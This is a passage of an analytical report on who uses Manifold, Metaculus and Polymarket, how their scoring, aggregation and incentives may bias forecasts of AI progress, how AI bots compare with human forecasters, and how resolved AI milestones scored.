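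The survey's respondents weren't a random sample, so the margin of error that a random sample of 150 would have, about 8 percentage points on a 50–50 split, doesn't apply. The philosophy post gives no date or recruitment method. Several respondents discussed ChatGPT, so they were writing after its release in November 2022, and their views may have changed as AI has developed since. Respondents had also reached the fifth section of a questionnaire that asked about the Continuum Hypothesis, a problem in set theory, and casual users had probably given up by then. Users could bet on the results, which gave some of them a small reason to choose answers that would help their bets.

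Plasma Bloggin's post only summarizes the survey's results on politics and sex. Democrats outnumbered Republicans by even more than the author had expected, and the sex ratio was more skewed than an earlier user survey had suggested. If these results are right, Manifold's users lean the opposite way politically from the Trump-supporting crypto crowd that critics saw on Polymarket in 2024. However, the survey counts all respondents equally, regardless of how much mana they hold, and no survey has asked the owners of the largest accounts how they vote or when they expect AGI.

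More recent evidence on the users comes mainly from the company. In Manifold's March 2025 letter to investors, Stephen Grugett, its chief executive, wrote that a "significant fraction" of active users worked at firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, the hedge fund Bridgewater and the trading firm Jane Street. Grugett gave no number, and he had a reason to emphasize these users, since Manifold planned to earn money by helping technology and finance firms recruit them. But if even a few of the people trading AI questions help to build the models, their bets may reflect information that outsiders lack, as well as assumptions they share with their colleagues.

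In the same letter, Grugett set out a plan to narrow the user base by recruiting from technology and finance, because recruiting more widely could "dilute" it. He also wanted to make Manifold the leading site for AI forecasting. Manifold thus chose to have an unusual user base, while most venues end up with one as a side effect of their rules.

The crowd at Manifest in June 2026 still seemed remote from the betting industry. According to an account on the Greek site hashmag.gr (2026), a reporter there mentioned a viral Kalshi advertisement starring the actor Timothée Chalamet, and almost none of the academics, startup founders and traders had heard of it.

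### The trial of cash prizes

In 2024 Manifold tried to add real money. *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* reported that its growth and revenue had been unimpressive. The founders hoped cash prizes would help. Chen left the company around this time, though not explicitly because of the change.

Most US states ban unlicensed gambling but allow companies to run prize sweepstakes, and some online casinos use this as a loophole. Customers buy points that have no cash value and receive sweepstakes tokens as a free bonus, then bet the tokens and exchange the winnings for money. To keep up the appearance of a free draw, the casinos must also give tokens to anyone who asks by post. One of them, Chumba Casino, was giving $5 for each handwritten card.

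Manifold's sweepstakes system used two currencies, mana and "sweepcash". Every question kept its mana market, and selected questions also had a sweepcash market, according to Manifold's help text under *Will Ukraine control any part of Crimea for at least a week before the end of 2025?*. Users couldn't convert mana into sweepcash. According to Manifold's *Sweepstakes FAQ*, staff chose which questions qualified, and users could withdraw winnings of $25 or more. Real prizes also required stricter rules. For example, Manifold could no longer cancel questions that had no clear answer.

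Manifold reduced the value of mana to prepare for cash prizes. Chen explained that users held about $1.2 million worth of mana, while the company had $1.5 million in the bank. Manifold wanted to be able to back its prizes in full and keep operating, so it planned to change the donation rate to 1,000 mana per dollar. People who had been forecasting for charity therefore lost much of their reward just as Manifold introduced cash prizes.

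Manifold ended its trial of cash markets within a year of announcing it. Cash markets due to close before 3 March 2025 finished as normal, and in its shutdown notice Manifold gave users until 28 March to withdraw or donate their sweepcash. Staff partially settled the longer-running cash markets without waiting for the outcome, while the mana markets on the same questions continued.

Grugett gave investors two reasons for the shutdown. The first was that the rules on real-money betting had loosened under the Trump administration, so a legal workaround was no longer worth much, and established companies like Kalshi were in a better position to benefit. The second, which he called more important, was that usage had fallen short of expectations. Two currencies made the site confusing, and users associated Manifold so strongly with play money that they found it hard to adjust. He reported that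 sign-ups and activity rose after the shutdown for the first time in months, but gave no figures.

The trial doesn't really show that Manifold's users don't care about money. Cash was available only on questions that staff had picked, through an awkward legal device, at a time when Kalshi and Polymarket were growing fast. Users who wanted to bet serious money could go to those sites instead, as Abramovitch did, so the people who stayed on Manifold were those who preferred mana or at least didn't mind it.

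The paired markets could have supported a much better test, because the site showed a mana price and a sweepcash price at the same time on selected questions. If users were buying YES on AI questions with mana for fun or to make a point, the mana price should have been higher than the sweepcash price. Grugett's letter does not compare the two. A higher mana price would have been good evidence of expressive trading. Similar prices would have been harder to interpret, because people who sincerely expect rapid progress would pay too much in both currencies, and traders could have copied one price from the other.

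In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi planned to place random bets in many of Manifold's sweepcash markets and track the prices afterwards. A random bet carries no information, so well-informed traders should reverse its effect on the price. If the effect lingers, a bet placed out of enthusiasm for AI could distort a price for just as long.

Manifold no longer offers cash betting itself. In November 2026 it had a play-money contract with 104 traders, *Anthropic IPO Market Cap (MNX)*, that tracked a futures price on the exchange MNX and included a link for anyone who wanted to trade the futures themselves. Because the reference price comes from an outside exchange, the views of Manifold's users should affect the contract's price less than they would on an ordinary question.

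### Whether mana measures judgement

Journalists and bloggers sometimes quote Manifold's prices as the considered view of the rationalist community. In 2024, a user with a streak of about 400 days on the site objected that Manifold is a strange kind of social media and shouldn't be taken as the collective view of rationalists or effective altruists.

The main complaint was about how people acquire mana. It is supposed to build up with those who forecast well, so that their opinions count for more, but there were many other ways to get it. Users could buy mana or earn it by writing popular questions. They could bet that they would finish their own chores and then do them. They could bet quickly when someone posted the answer in the comments, since markets often stayed open after the news was out. The wealthiest users could profit from questions about what other wealthy users would do, which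 the site's regulars call "whalebait". Some people opened extra accounts, gambled recklessly with them and abandoned the ones that lost.

This matters because a market corrects itself only if traders who are wrong lose their influence. If a user who is always wrong about AI can refill their account by writing popular questions, that user's errors keep affecting the price. The critic added that the owners of a few very rich accounts had held prices on some questions about human extinction where they wanted them.

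A Manifold employee replied that the critic was judging the site by its least serious questions. Users had created more than 130,000 markets by then, many of them on personal questions, which are hard to forecast. That would explain part of the gap between Manifold's Brier score of 0.168 and the 0.111 that Metaculus had reported for its own questions. The company had also cut the bonuses and stopped accounts from going into debt. Traders could profit by betting against any lasting bias.

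They also disagreed about Scott Alexander's annual forecasting contest. In 2023, Manifold did worse than a simple average of forecasts from the same number of people. That result worried the employee, but he or she pointed out that Manifold had finished in the 99.5th percentile the year before. Two contests with opposite results are weak evidence about Manifold's accuracy.

The employee's reply is fair about overall accuracy, and the employee could point to more than 1,000 questions on AI safety that hardly anyone else was asking. The reply is weaker on whether traders will correct a biased price, since they can win very little mana on a small question. The critic's description of Manifold as social media is partly subjective. When a user asked whether most members would call Manifold their main social network if polled in 2025, traders put the chance at 9%, though only 29 people had traded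 on the question.

### Why opening prices run too high

The critic had also noticed that Manifold's prices were biased towards YES. In Expertium's study, prices were on average about 8 percentage points too high three days after a question opened, 6 points too high halfway through its life, and 1 point too high three days before it resolved. Only about 36% of the questions resolved YES.

Anyone who looks only at AI questions can easily mistake this for enthusiasm about AI. People tend to write these questions so that YES means progress, such as a model passing an exam or a company releasing a system by June. If the probabilities on new questions are 8 points too high on every subject, then new AI questions will usually overstate progress, even if the traders have no particular hopes for AI.

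Early prices could be too high because traders haven't got round to most of the questions yet, even if no one is optimistic. Expertium found that early prices cluster around 50%. Suppose every question opened at 50% and traders gradually moved the average price towards the true average of 36%. If they had covered a little under half of that distance by the third day, the average price would be 44%, which is 8 points too high.

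Expertium suspected that the New Year's resolutions accounted for a good part of the lean, since only 16.3% of them resolved YES. Their early prices scored as badly as if every one had been at about 36%, or 20 points too high. But there were only 6,082 of them. Even if the study had covered just 50,000 questions, an error of that size would account for about 2.4 points of the 8-point lean, so other causes must have contributed too.

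Part of the lean may come from the study's method. Expertium dropped questions that resolved within a week of opening. A question like "Will this happen by December?" can resolve YES on any day, but normally resolves NO only at the deadline. Dropping questions that resolved quickly therefore removes some YESes but keeps comparable questions that resolved NO, which makes the remaining questions look overpriced. A reader pointed out that the filters used information nobody had at the time of the forecast, and Expertium agreed and planned to withdraw the post while reworking it. The analysis was difficult to fix because Manifold overwrites a question's planned closing date when it resolves early.

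The lean is probably real, since the critic had seen it two years earlier on a different chart, but 8 points is only a rough estimate. Another user, looking only at markets since July 2023, found that prices halfway through each market were well calibrated. Manifold has claimed that its forecasts are on average within 4 points of the true probability.

Expertium also calculated a skill score for each topic, which compares the market with someone who knows only how often questions on that topic resolve YES. If that share is b, a person who always forecasts b gets a Brier score of b(1 − b), and

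skill = 1 − Brier score / (b(1 − b)).

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and the person who always says b scores 0.

| Topic | Questions | Resolved YES | Skill three days after opening | Skill three days before resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US politics | 6,146 | 35.6% | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| AI | 4,215 | 31.8% | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| Sport | 3,412 | 41.3% | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| OpenAI | 1,314 | 33.6% | 0.23 | 0.68 |
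| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 36.8% | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| AI safety | 464 | 24.4% | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| 2024 resolutions | 6,082 | 16.3% | −0.28 | 0.75 |

On AI questions, someone who always forecast 31.8% would have a Brier score of 0.217. The market's early prices scored about 0.181, only a little better, and its late prices scored about 0.079. Despite their interest in the subject, Manifold's users are at first no more skilful on AI than on sport, and less skilful than on US politics. But some subjects are more predictable than others, so the table can't show which users understand their subject best.

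The lean towards YES explains little of the early weakness. If every price were 8 points too high, correcting them all would improve the Brier score by 0.08², or 0.0064. Most of the error comes from not knowing which events will happen. The difference between 44% and 36% might still matter to a reader looking up a single question.

Manifold's forecasts became more accurate as a question's total trading volume rose to about 10,000 mana, with most of the gain in the first 1,000, and then stopped improving. For AI questions, the time until resolution matters more than volume. A few days after a question opened, forecasts had essentially no skill if it took a year or more to resolve. A new Manifold forecast about what AI will do several years from now therefore deserves little more trust than the share of similar questions that resolve YES.

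Separating a general bias toward YES from a bias toward AI progress would take questions worded both ways. Suppose traders overprice YES by g points on every question and also overprice AI progress by e points. Prices will then be g + e points too high on questions where YES means progress, and g − e points too high on questions where YES means a setback, such as whether a company will delay its next model. If the first group were 12 points too high and the second 4, g would be 8 (half their sum) and e would be 4 (half their difference). Expertium's table has no average prices by topic, so it can't be used to calculate g or e, but anyone could calculate them from the price histories Manifold publishes for every question.

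A sample that leaves out open questions would make past prices look too low, because the questions about whether AI will do something by 2035 that have resolved so far are mostly ones where it already has. This is the opposite of the bias from dropping questions that resolved YES quickly, and it is strongest for the long-range questions that interest Manifold's users most.

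## Metaculus's forecasters

Metaculus hosts many of the same long-range AI questions as Manifold, but its users can't build up large winnings and use them to move the forecast. Each user has one standing forecast per question, so the published number depends on who participates and how often they return. There is very little data on who these users are.

### What is known about the users

Nobody has published a representative survey of Metaculus's users. The site doesn't collect demographic data on its forecasters, according to *On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts* (2025), which analysed forecasts by 47 of them and put the community's size at about 15,000.

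The closest group with published demographics is the forecasters the Good Judgment Project recruited for a US government-funded tournament in the early 2010s. *ForecastBench* (2024), which compares AI systems with human forecasters, quotes an older description of them as 83% men and 74% US citizens, with an average age of 40. *ForecastBench* collected no such data on the superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) in its own study. Metaculus's regulars might be similar to the Good Judgment Project's forecasters, but that is a guess.

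Metaculus's history suggests more about its users' interests than about their age or sex. According to *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023), the site has operated since 2015 and is a public benefit corporation, a company that commits to a public purpose as well as profit. Its co-founder Anthony Aguirre also helped found the Future of Life Institute, which works on the safety of AI and other powerful technologies. By August 2022, Metaculus had received $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism, and over $300,000 from Effective Altruism Funds.

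Metaculus has said it focuses on AI, biosecurity, climate change and nuclear risk. Any user can propose a question, but moderators choose which ones to publish and give low priority to those outside the site's main subjects. Winners can donate their prize money to charity through the site. In 2026, Metaculus also hosted the annual contest of Astral Codex Ten, the blog that sent Manifold many of its first users. Readers of the blog suggested all the questions, and prizes totaled $10,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026).

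Rationalists and effective altruists are probably heavily overrepresented on Metaculus, given the site's history. But nobody has counted them, and their share could be quite different on AI questions than on questions about elections or disease.

### How scores and prizes select people

Metaculus rewards people who forecast a lot. According to its announcement of the scoring system, the Baseline Accuracy leaderboard adds up scores across questions, so people who make many accurate forecasts rank higher than those who make few. A second leaderboard compares forecasters with their peers. Two others reward comments and question writing, which favours people who like to explain themselves in public.

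Medals also lose value quickly, so people who stop competing soon fall down the rankings. A gold medal is worth 10 ranking points, a silver 4 and a bronze 1, and the points halve every year. A three-year-old gold is therefore worth 1.25 points, slightly more than a new bronze.

The most popular tournament for humans is the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on current events. Its prizes are small. The Cup that began in August 2026 offers $5,000, plus $2,500 if the community beats a guest forecaster, the Spanish data journalist Kiko Llaneras (Metaculus, 2026). That is enough to encourage a keen hobbyist, but a professional trader could probably earn more elsewhere.

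Most people who enter the Cup forecast on few of its questions. The table uses figures from *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), in which Metaculus summarises 11 of its own analyses.

| Cup | Entrants | Forecast on more than 75% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 551 | 51 |
| Fall 2025 | 539 | 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 1,130 | 54 |

The number of entrants doubled while the number of regulars hardly changed, which makes rankings in the Cup easy to misread. In spring 2026, one of Metaculus's own bots finished 33rd, in the top 3% of entrants. But all 32 entrants who beat it were among the 54 regulars, so it did worse than most regulars. In a news report reposted as Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025), Ben Wilson, an engineer at Metaculus, similarly noted that most contestants in the summer 2025 Cup were amateurs.

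The scoring system also gives users a reason to copy the community prediction, which they can usually see before they enter their own forecast. Someone who knows nothing about a question will probably score better by entering that number than by guessing. Each copied forecast makes the crowd look larger without adding information, and it reinforces the view the majority already held.

### The professional panels

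Metaculus pays a much smaller group, its Pro Forecasters, to work on particular projects. A Pro must normally have at least a year of experience and have forecast on at least 75 questions, across several subjects, that have since resolved. Metaculus chooses Pros mainly from its leaderboards, giving the most weight to accuracy relative to other users but also considering their comments. It looks for people who explain their reasoning clearly and disagree politely. Some projects are private, so the public never sees those forecasts.

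The phrase "Metaculus forecasters expect" can refer to hundreds of self-selected users or to a panel of about ten people with good records. The well-known Metaculus dates for AGI come from the self-selected users. Articles about AI timelines sometimes list these dates among expert forecasts, although anyone can register and most users aren't specialists in AI.

The Pros also tend to be more accurate than the crowd. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes a Metaculus chart on which general-purpose AI models were approaching the community prediction in May 2026 but were still far behind the Pros. Good results from the Pros therefore don't show that the community prediction is equally good, and the Pros shouldn't be blamed when it is odd.

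A professional panel might still share the crowd's expectations about AI, because most of its members come from the same community. Metaculus selects them for their accuracy on resolved questions, most of which are short-term. A forecaster can therefore qualify by predicting elections and inflation well while holding the same untested view of the 2040s as other users of the site.

### What a median does with a skewed crowd

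Suppose the crowd in the earlier example has 400 members, of whom 320 say 60% and 80 say 20%. The median is 60%, and the 80 sceptics can't outweigh the majority by staking more, as they could in a market. They can only try to change people's minds by writing comments. The published forecast therefore directly reflects a prior that most active users share.

Until a question resolves, Metaculus calculates the community prediction much like a poll of active users, because forecasters' track records no longer affect how much weight each person gets. Metaculus rejects the comparison with opinion polls because its questions have right answers and its forecasters build up track records.

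The main adjustment is for recency. Metaculus numbers the forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the nth one a weight proportional to

w(n) = e^√n.

This formula heavily favours recent forecasts. With 400 forecasters, the newest 26 have half of the total weight. If 26 of the 80 sceptics resubmitted their existing forecasts on the same day, the published forecast would fall from 60% to 20%. Real opinions are more spread out, so the change would be less abrupt. Metaculus's rule of thumb is that about √N people, or 20 in this case, need to forecast or update to change the published forecast substantially.

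The weighting helps the forecast respond to news, but it also gives extra influence to people who follow the subject closely. On AI questions, these people presumably read about AI every day. They may be better informed than the rest, more committed to the shared prior, or both. A burst of enthusiasm after a model release could move the forecast even if long-standing sceptics still disagreed, because the sceptics' forecasts would count for less until they reaffirmed them.

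The Metaculus Prediction, the older aggregate that weighted people by their record, also extremised forecasts, pushing them towards 0% or 100% to correct for an overly cautious crowd. Metaculus once advertised it as 24% better than the median on yes-or-no questions, but a user who reanalysed the record couldn't find a way to reproduce that figure. Extremising would also make some shared errors worse. If the crowd says 60% and the right answer is 40%, pushing the forecast up to 65% increases the error.

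Some older research on Metaculus evaluated this discontinued aggregate. For example, *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* used it to represent the crowd in a study of exchange rates, so the paper's results don't directly measure the accuracy of the number the site publishes now.

For numeric questions, each forecaster enters a probability distribution, and Metaculus averages the distributions instead of taking the median forecast, according to its analysis of a spring tournament (Metaculus, 2026). It presumably does the same for date questions, which use the same kind of distribution. Suppose the 400 people above are asked when some AI milestone will arrive, and the majority gives it a 60% chance of arriving before 2035 while the minority gives it 20%. If we ignore recency, the combined distribution gives 52%, the same as the market price in the earlier example when the majority's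 side held 80% of the wealth.

A yes-or-no question on whether the milestone will arrive before 2035 would show 60%, so the same people with the same beliefs would produce forecasts 8 points apart. The minority influences the date question only in proportion to its size.

The headline forecast for such a question is the median of the combined distribution, which can hide how much weight users give to extreme outcomes. *Metaculus and medians* gives the example of a forecast of monkeypox infections with a median of about 250,000 and a mean of 1,729,000. The mean was much higher because the crowd saw some chance of a very large outbreak. Similarly, users who think AGI may be a century away would make the mean arrival date much later but might barely change the median.

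### AI systems enter the contests

Metaculus now also runs forecasting tournaments for bots. It offers bot makers $175,000 a year in prizes, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), far more than people can win in the Cup. The rules in Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* (2026) forbid human involvement in a bot's forecasts and require the bot to post a comment explaining each forecast.

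Bots can also enter the Cup, but they can't win its prizes (Metaculus, 2026). They have improved quickly. In summer 2025, a bot from the startup Mantic came eighth, the first bot to reach the top ten. In spring 2026, a bot from another startup, Preseen, came third behind two humans. AI systems took the top two places in the summer Cup that ended in September 2026 (Agence France-Presse, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026).

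Metaculus's users hadn't expected this. In July they gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup, according to Alexander. One result is weak evidence that 15% was too low, but it is some evidence against the idea that they always expect too much from AI.

The Cup is a noisy test because it has only about 50 or 60 questions and people answer different numbers of them. Metaculus also runs a more careful comparison, in which ten Pros and the ten best bots forecast the same questions and each team's answers are combined into one forecast. The bots trailed by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, and the gap was 1.25 points in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a gap of 0.26 points on questions from May to August, with a p-value of 0.935. That is a statistical tie, although four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot.

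### Whether machines dilute the crowd's views or inherit them

Metaculus leaves bots out of the community prediction by default, so they haven't directly diluted it. Including them all might make it worse. When Wilson combined all 274 bots in the summer tournament, their joint forecast trailed the Pros by 12.08 points per question, apparently because the weaker bots lowered its score.

It is much harder to keep out the AI that people use themselves. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that top human forecasters already use AI for research and analysis. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, improved accuracy by 24% to 28%.

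If many users consult the same few models, the crowd could become more accurate but less independent. Suppose everyone's errors are equally large and any two people's errors have a correlation of r. The average of N forecasts is then about as accurate as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.3, a crowd of 1,000 is worth only about three independent forecasters. Human users with a shared prior already have this problem. AI advice would reduce it if the models disagreed with the community about AI, but could make it worse if they had learned their views from the community.

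Models have many opportunities to copy human forecasts. They train on huge amounts of public text, which very likely includes forecasting sites and rationalist blogs, and many bots search the news, where journalists quote prediction markets. To prevent copying, Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots in its comparison.

The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots supplies the question, its background, the rules for resolving it, the date and a summary of the news, but not the community prediction. These bots therefore can't copy the community prediction unless it appears in the news summary. Other people's bots may use whatever information they can find.

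Metaculus also has evidence that steering a model towards the crowd's views can make its forecasts worse. It optimised a prompt for GPT-4.1 to keep the model's forecasts close to the community prediction. The new prompt beat the original when Metaculus scored both against the community's predictions, but it did worse on live questions, averaging 2.76 points against the original's 4.71. The community predictions used for tuning may have been out of date, which is one of several explanations that Metaculus hasn't tested.

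Bots and humans sometimes disagree sharply about AI. The Pros gave a 0.7% chance that a Metaculus bot would finish in the top 100 of a contest in early 2025, while the bots gave an 81% chance. A Metaculus bot did finish in the top 100. Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* attributes the difference partly to the bots' optimism about AI progress and partly to their failure to discover that the Metaculus bots were then ranked 277th and 299th. The gap shows that the bots hadn't copied the Pros, but Metaculus chose this example because the gap was so large, so it can't show which way bots usually lean.

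There is stronger evidence of reliance on human forecasts on ForecastBench, which takes about half of its questions from Manifold, Polymarket, Metaculus and a similar site. *The copier line* found that 442 of its 527 forecasters did worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. The 442 can't all have copied the price exactly, or they would have done as well as it did. But they could have started from the price and adjusted it, and their forecasts would then have kept much of any error the human crowd had made.

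Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, argues in *Not So Fast* that an AI anchored to market prices will move whenever the market moves. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but the logic is sound. If a bot gives 70% of the weight to a crowd forecast that is 12 points too high, that error adds 8.4 points to the bot's forecast. A person who consults both the crowd and the bot may take their agreement as confirmation, although much of that agreement comes from the bot's reliance on the crowd.

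Agreement alone doesn't show whether one forecaster influenced another, since they may agree because both are right. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes forecasts by experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies' systems side by side, along with the systems' explanations. Anyone can search these explanations for references to Metaculus or market prices, though a model could be influenced by a number it never mentions.

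A randomised experiment would give a clearer answer. Researchers could ask two copies of a model the same questions about AI, show the community prediction to only one, and measure how much closer its forecasts were to that prediction than the other copy's. The experiment would still miss the effect of any views the model had absorbed from the community's writing during training, because both copies would have them.

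## AI questions that have resolved

If a site's users share an expectation about AI, their forecasts should repeatedly miss in the same direction. Testing this requires resolved questions and a measure that shows the direction of the errors, which the Brier score does not.

### Signed error

The signed error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0, as in the Brier score). Checking AI forecasts for bias requires wording every question so that 1 means faster progress. For example, a 10% chance that a company delays its next model becomes a 90% chance that it doesn't. A positive average error then means that the crowd expected too much progress, and a negative one too little.

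Suppose two venues forecast the same ten AI milestones and five of them happen. The first venue's forecast was 70% for every milestone, and the second's was 30%. Both get a Brier score of 0.29, so they look equally good, but their average signed errors are +20 and −20 percentage points.

A signed error on one question provides almost no information. A 70% forecast will be 30 points too low if the event happens and 70 points too high if it doesn't, even if 70% was the best possible estimate.

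### Metaculus's early record

In 2023, Metaculus replied to a claim that its yes-or-no forecasts on AI were "near chance". It calculated a Brier score of 0.207 (lower is better) for the community prediction on 64 resolved questions. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, and picking probabilities at random would score about 0.33. The critics' figure of 0.237 came from a small subset of the questions.

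Metaculus also scored 88 AI questions with numerical answers, using the continuous ranked probability score. This treats a forecast as a series of yes-or-no forecasts (will the answer be below 10, below 11 and so on) and averages their Brier scores. The community scored 0.096, while a forecast that treated every answer in the allowed range as equally likely would have scored 0.172. Metaculus put the probability of doing that badly by bad luck at under 0.1%.

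The crowd did better than a coin flip, but that is easy when most of the milestones people ask about don't happen in time. Neither score shows whether the forecasts were too high or too low. An outside forecaster had already examined that in a review that Metaculus recommends alongside its own. The forecaster used the community prediction from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer became obvious.

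The review included 41 resolved questions on whether some development would happen by a given date. The community's forecasts implied that about 17.5 of the developments would happen, and 11 did. The forecasts were therefore too high by an average of 16 percentage points, overestimating the pace of progress. If the forecasts had been right on average and the questions independent, there would have been only a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer developments happening. The outcomes of AI questions tend to be correlated, so the true probability is higher.

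The community's Brier score did not show that its forecasts were too high. The score was 0.203, almost exactly what would be expected if the same forecasts had been perfectly calibrated. Yet someone who had said 27% on every question, the share that came true, would have scored slightly better, at 0.196. Nobody knew that share in advance, so the comparison is a little unfair to the community. Taking 16 percentage points off each of its forecasts would have improved its score to about 0.178. The community could apparently tell likely developments from unlikely ones, but its forecasts were too high overall, and the two effects on its score roughly cancelled out.

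Forecasts may have started too high for reasons other than enthusiasm about AI. The reviewer had found a similar tendency on Metaculus's longer-range questions in general, and Manifold's prices lean towards YES on all subjects. Some AI milestones weren't reached, apparently because nobody tried, and one team met a technical target but didn't submit the work to a journal, which the question required. Forecasters in any field could overlook such things.

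The forecasts on the review's 16 numerical questions showed no lean. Eight questions resolved on the side of faster or more dangerous AI than the crowd had forecast, and eight on the other side. But the forecasts were much too confident. Only two answers fell inside the range the crowd had given a 50% chance, when about eight should have.

### Why early arrivals dominate

The same review also covered questions about when something would happen, and these seem to show the opposite pattern. Seven had resolved, and in six of them the event happened before the crowd's median date. In five of those six, the crowd had given the event less than a 25% chance of happening by then.

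A question about a date resolves only when the event happens. Suppose a perfect forecaster gives median dates ten years away for 100 milestones. Two years later, perhaps ten of them have happened. All ten came earlier than the median dates, and the questions about milestones that will come late are still open, so someone who studied only the resolved questions would conclude that the forecaster was too pessimistic about progress.

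To avoid this problem, the reviewer checked how likely the crowd had thought it was that each of the 41 date questions, open or resolved, would resolve by the time of the review.

| Chance the crowd gave of resolving by then | Questions | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| 75% or more | 5 | 2 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 |
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |

Even if every forecast in the top three rows was at the bottom of its range, the crowd would have expected 5.75 of those 11 questions to resolve, but four did. This is a slight hint that the crowd was too optimistic about speed, the reverse of what the seven resolved questions suggested. The evidence is weak because one of the unresolved questions perhaps should have resolved, according to its comments. The bottom row is inconclusive because the crowd could have expected anywhere from none to seven of its 30 questions to resolve.

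Administrative delays in resolving questions can also distort the sample. Someone who wrote many of the unresolved AI questions on Metaculus told the reviewer that there was a plan to settle up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but eighteen months later the plan had not been carried out.

All of these forecasts date from before 2023, and both the crowd and AI have changed since then. The review is decent evidence that Metaculus's users once expected slightly too much of AI in the short run, but it can't show what they expect now.

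### The Mathematical Olympiad and other recent milestones

Comparing the crowds on two venues requires a question worded the same way on both and a price from each on the same day. The difference between the two prices shows which crowd leans further towards fast progress. This doesn't depend on the outcome, which cancels when one venue's signed error is subtracted from the other's. The outcome is needed only to tell which venue's forecast was closer.

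Questions about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best secondary-school students, show how hard it is to find such a match. Before the July 2025 contest, no AI system had reached a gold-medal score, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Manifold and Polymarket both had questions on whether one would reach that score in 2025.

The price on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* was 69% at one point, fell to 52%, and stood at 44% some time after the middle of June. On 19 July a researcher at OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reports that the model worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or the internet. That seems to meet Manifold's conditions. If so, the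 signed error went from −31 points to −56, and a crowd with a reputation for AI enthusiasm moved away from the right answer as the contest approached.

One reason to sell, which commenters noted, was that leading models had scored under 5% on the American olympiad that helps select IMO contestants, although a newer model soon scored about 25%. One person bet 500 mana on NO after hearing an interview with the mathematician Terence Tao.

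While Manifold was at about 70%, another commenter pointed out that "money markets" were at 30%. This 40-point gap is weak evidence that technology enthusiasts were more optimistic than people betting real money, because the two prices were probably for different questions. Someone replied that the money markets were probably about an open-source AI. Polymarket's contract, as shown on the data site Struct, did have different terms. Its sources were the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad, two separate contests for AI systems, and it would pay if either demonstrated that an AI had won. OpenAI's result came from neither. The contract attracted 929 traders and $1 million in volume, and its last trades valued Yes at a tenth of a cent.

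If the 30% was Polymarket's price (the commenter didn't say), it was 30 points too high under the contract's rules but 70 points too low as a forecast of what AI could do. Whether the traders' forecast was too high or too low depends on which question they were answering, and some of them may not have read the rules either. Polymarket used the same sources for its 2026 market, a small one with 99 traders, where Yes traded at 82 cents.

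The outcome of bets on Time magazine's 2025 Person of the Year also depended on wording. Time chose the "Architects of AI", and 404 Media reported that Kalshi and Polymarket both ruled against people who had bet on "AI". Polymarket's customers had spent more than $6 million betting on AI to win.

The table adds three other recent milestones, two of them from the Metaculus forecasts about bots in the previous section. The price for GPT-5, an OpenAI model, comes from Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week*. Errors are in percentage points, and a minus sign means the forecasters expected too little progress.

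| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold level at the 2025 IMO | Manifold | 44% | Happened in July | −56 |
| AI gold in 2025 according to either of two named contests | Money markets, probably Polymarket | About 30% | Yes fell to 0.1 cents | +30 |
| GPT-5 open to the public by 10 August 2025 | Polymarket | 75% | Released on 7 August | −25 |
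| A Metaculus bot finishes in the top 100 of an early 2025 contest | Metaculus Pros | 0.7% | Happened | −99 |
| A bot wins the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup | Metaculus users | 15% | Happened | −85 |

These five events aren't good evidence that forecasters now underestimate AI. Four of them happened, and when an event happens the signed error can't be positive, so a list of AI's successes will make any crowd look too pessimistic. The Pros' 0.7% was also a hand-picked example.

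A fair test would need many more questions, chosen before anyone knew the results, and would have to include milestones that AI missed. With five independent questions forecast at around 50%, chance typically moves the average signed error by 22 points in either direction. The cases are still evidence against the idea that people on Manifold and Metaculus always expect too much of AI. They don't show which venue forecasts best, because each forecast was made a different length of time before its event.

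Some contracts are of little use even when their price records are still available. Polymarket's "nothing ever happens" contract for AI in 2025, also listed by Struct, paid only if none of five events occurred, including an IMO gold medal and scores of 90% and 85% on two difficult benchmarks. If each event had an independent 20% chance, the fair price for "nothing" would have been 33 cents. A low price could therefore have looked like excitement about AI even if traders thought each event unlikely.

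### Betting on the best model

The largest regular AI contracts are bets on which company will have the top model at the end of the month. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) gives the rules and 15 months of results. Both real-money sites settle these contracts using the text leaderboard on Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers. They turn off "style control", Arena's adjustment for features such as length and formatting, so a model can gain from answers that only look better.

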